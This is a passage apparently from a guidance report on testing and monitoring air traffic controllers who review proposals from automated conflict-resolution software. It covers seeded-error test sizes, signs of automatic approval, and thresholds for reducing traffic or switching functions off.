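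The test has to count correct proposals that the controller wrongly changed, as well as errors caught and time taken. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe. A controller who catches 12 of them but replaces 15 safe proposals with unsafe ones leaves 23 unsafe clearances, three more than the software would have issued alone. Most changes will be harmless and stylistic, so experts should judge each final clearance without knowing whether it came from the controller or the software.

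Testers should then give the same traffic to controllers working with their present tools and to the software alone. They can change the callsigns and rotate the routes, as Metzger and Parasuraman did, so that nobody recognises a repeated conflict. If the controller and the software together lose separation as often as the software alone, the organisation has no evidence that the reviewer adds safety. If the two together do worse than controllers without the software, the system isn't ready. Losses of separation will be rare in every group, so the comparison should also count the failures to ensure separation that the Bluebird assessors looked for.

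### How many seeded errors a test needs

If a controller misses a share *p* of errors, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of no misses in *n* seeded errors is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A controller who misses 5 per cent of errors has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046 of catching all 60 errors in a test, and a controller who misses more has a lower probability. Catching all 60 therefore supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. Supporting a rate below 1 per cent requires about 300 errors without a miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

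If controllers miss one of 60 errors instead of none, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from about 5 per cent to nearly 8. Testers would need 93 errors with only one miss to bring it back to 5. Controllers will probably miss more than one, judging by the Vienna trials, where the rough minimum for the share of errors caught was 39 per cent. If they miss 12 of 60, the estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 32 per cent.

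These figures apply only to the kind of error and traffic tested. Testing 60 errors at each of four inspection points in normal, peak and quiet traffic requires 720 errors. A designer who cannot test that many should concentrate on the most dangerous combinations, such as missed conflicts at peak traffic, instead of spreading 60 errors across all 12 combinations and reporting one average.

Results from the same controller are not fully independent either, because some people check more carefully than others. Suppose six controllers each see ten errors, and the correlation between one controller's results is 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 60 errors count as about 32 independent ones. If the controllers caught every error, that would support a miss rate below about 9 per cent.

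### Why controllers do better when they know it is a test

On an ordinary day, expecting the software to be right leads reviewers to miss errors. Tests weaken that expectation because they usually contain more mistakes than real work does, and because controllers who know a test contains mistakes look for them.

Testing at the real error rate would take too long. If the software makes 20 proposals an hour and one in 500 is wrong, collecting 60 errors would take 1,500 hours of simulation. Including one error in every two-hour session cuts this to 120 hours, but makes errors 12.5 times as common as in real work.

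The most realistic result is how each controller responds to the system's first error after a long run of correct outputs. Once they have caught it, or learned that they missed it, they will check more closely. Testing sixty controllers with one error each is therefore more informative for a designer than testing six with ten each, though recruiting sixty costs more.

Testers can also place the errors in routine refresher sessions, most of which contain none. Controllers should agree beforehand that errors may appear during the year, without knowing when, and should hear the results afterwards. Even then, they know that the aircraft are simulated and that someone may be watching. An unfamiliar simulator can make people perform worse than usual, but on the whole a designer should expect controllers to miss more errors in service than in the test.

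### Monitoring the reviewer after launch

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it cannot distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, especially when errors are rare. If one proposal in 500 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer accepts 99.8 per cent.

Other measures are more useful in combination:

| Measure | Possible sign of automatic approval | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
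| Time from display to acceptance | Too short to read the proposal, or the same for easy and difficult conflicts | The controller had already found the same solution |
| Corrections | Fewer, although audits find as many errors as before | The errors have become less serious |
| Reversals, meaning accepted clearances that the controller soon changes | More of them | Weather or pilots' requests |
| Information opened before accepting | Controllers stop opening it | They know the traffic pattern well |

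Seeded-error tests make the time measure easier to interpret. Suppose controllers in the simulator missed 70 per cent of errors when they accepted within 5 seconds, and 15 per cent when they took longer. If quick acceptances in the control room rose from 20 to 60 per cent of all acceptances, the expected miss rate would rise from 26 to 48 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and a real calculation would have to allow for easy proposals, which need less time.

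Auditors can directly measure how often controllers miss the system's errors by checking a random sample of past proposals and looking up what the controller did with each wrong one. This is slow, because if one proposal in 500 is wrong, a sample of 5,000 contains only about ten errors.

Managers should use these measures to assess a sector or a shift, not to rank individual controllers. If controllers know that a fast acceptance counts against them, they can wait ten seconds before pressing the key, and the figures will improve without any extra checking.

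### When to cut traffic or switch a function off

The organisation needs to agree on its triggers before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| More aircraft in the sector than controllers could handle by hand in the simulator | Hold back arrivals or split the sector |
| More than half of proposals accepted within 5 seconds during a busy half-hour | Add a second controller and reduce the next half-hour's traffic |
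| Surveillance or flight-plan data late or missing | Switch off the functions that use them |
| Seven or more errors in an audit of 1,000 proposals, where the designer expected two | Switch the function off until engineers find the cause |
| A loss of separation after a controller approved a wrong clearance | Switch the function off and investigate |

The audit threshold is high enough to avoid most false alarms. If the true rate were still two in 1,000, fewer than one sample in 200 would contain seven or more errors by chance.

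Switching off a function returns its work to the controller, so traffic may have to fall before the switch-off. Suppose the illustrative sector holds 15 aircraft and controllers can handle 12 by hand. At 90 aircraft an hour, three will leave in about two minutes if no others enter. Aircraft already near the boundary will still arrive, so the supervisor has to ask neighbouring sectors to hold traffic back more than two minutes before the switch-off. If the software's output is dangerous, the function should go off at once, with a second controller helping until traffic falls.

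The explainability case study raises the question of who should have the authority to halt a trial but does not answer it. The controller and the supervisor should each have it, without first having to prove that the software is at fault. Turning the function back on should require more people and more evidence than halting the trial. Engineers should replay the incident through the repaired software, and controllers should repeat the seeded-error test for that kind of mistake.
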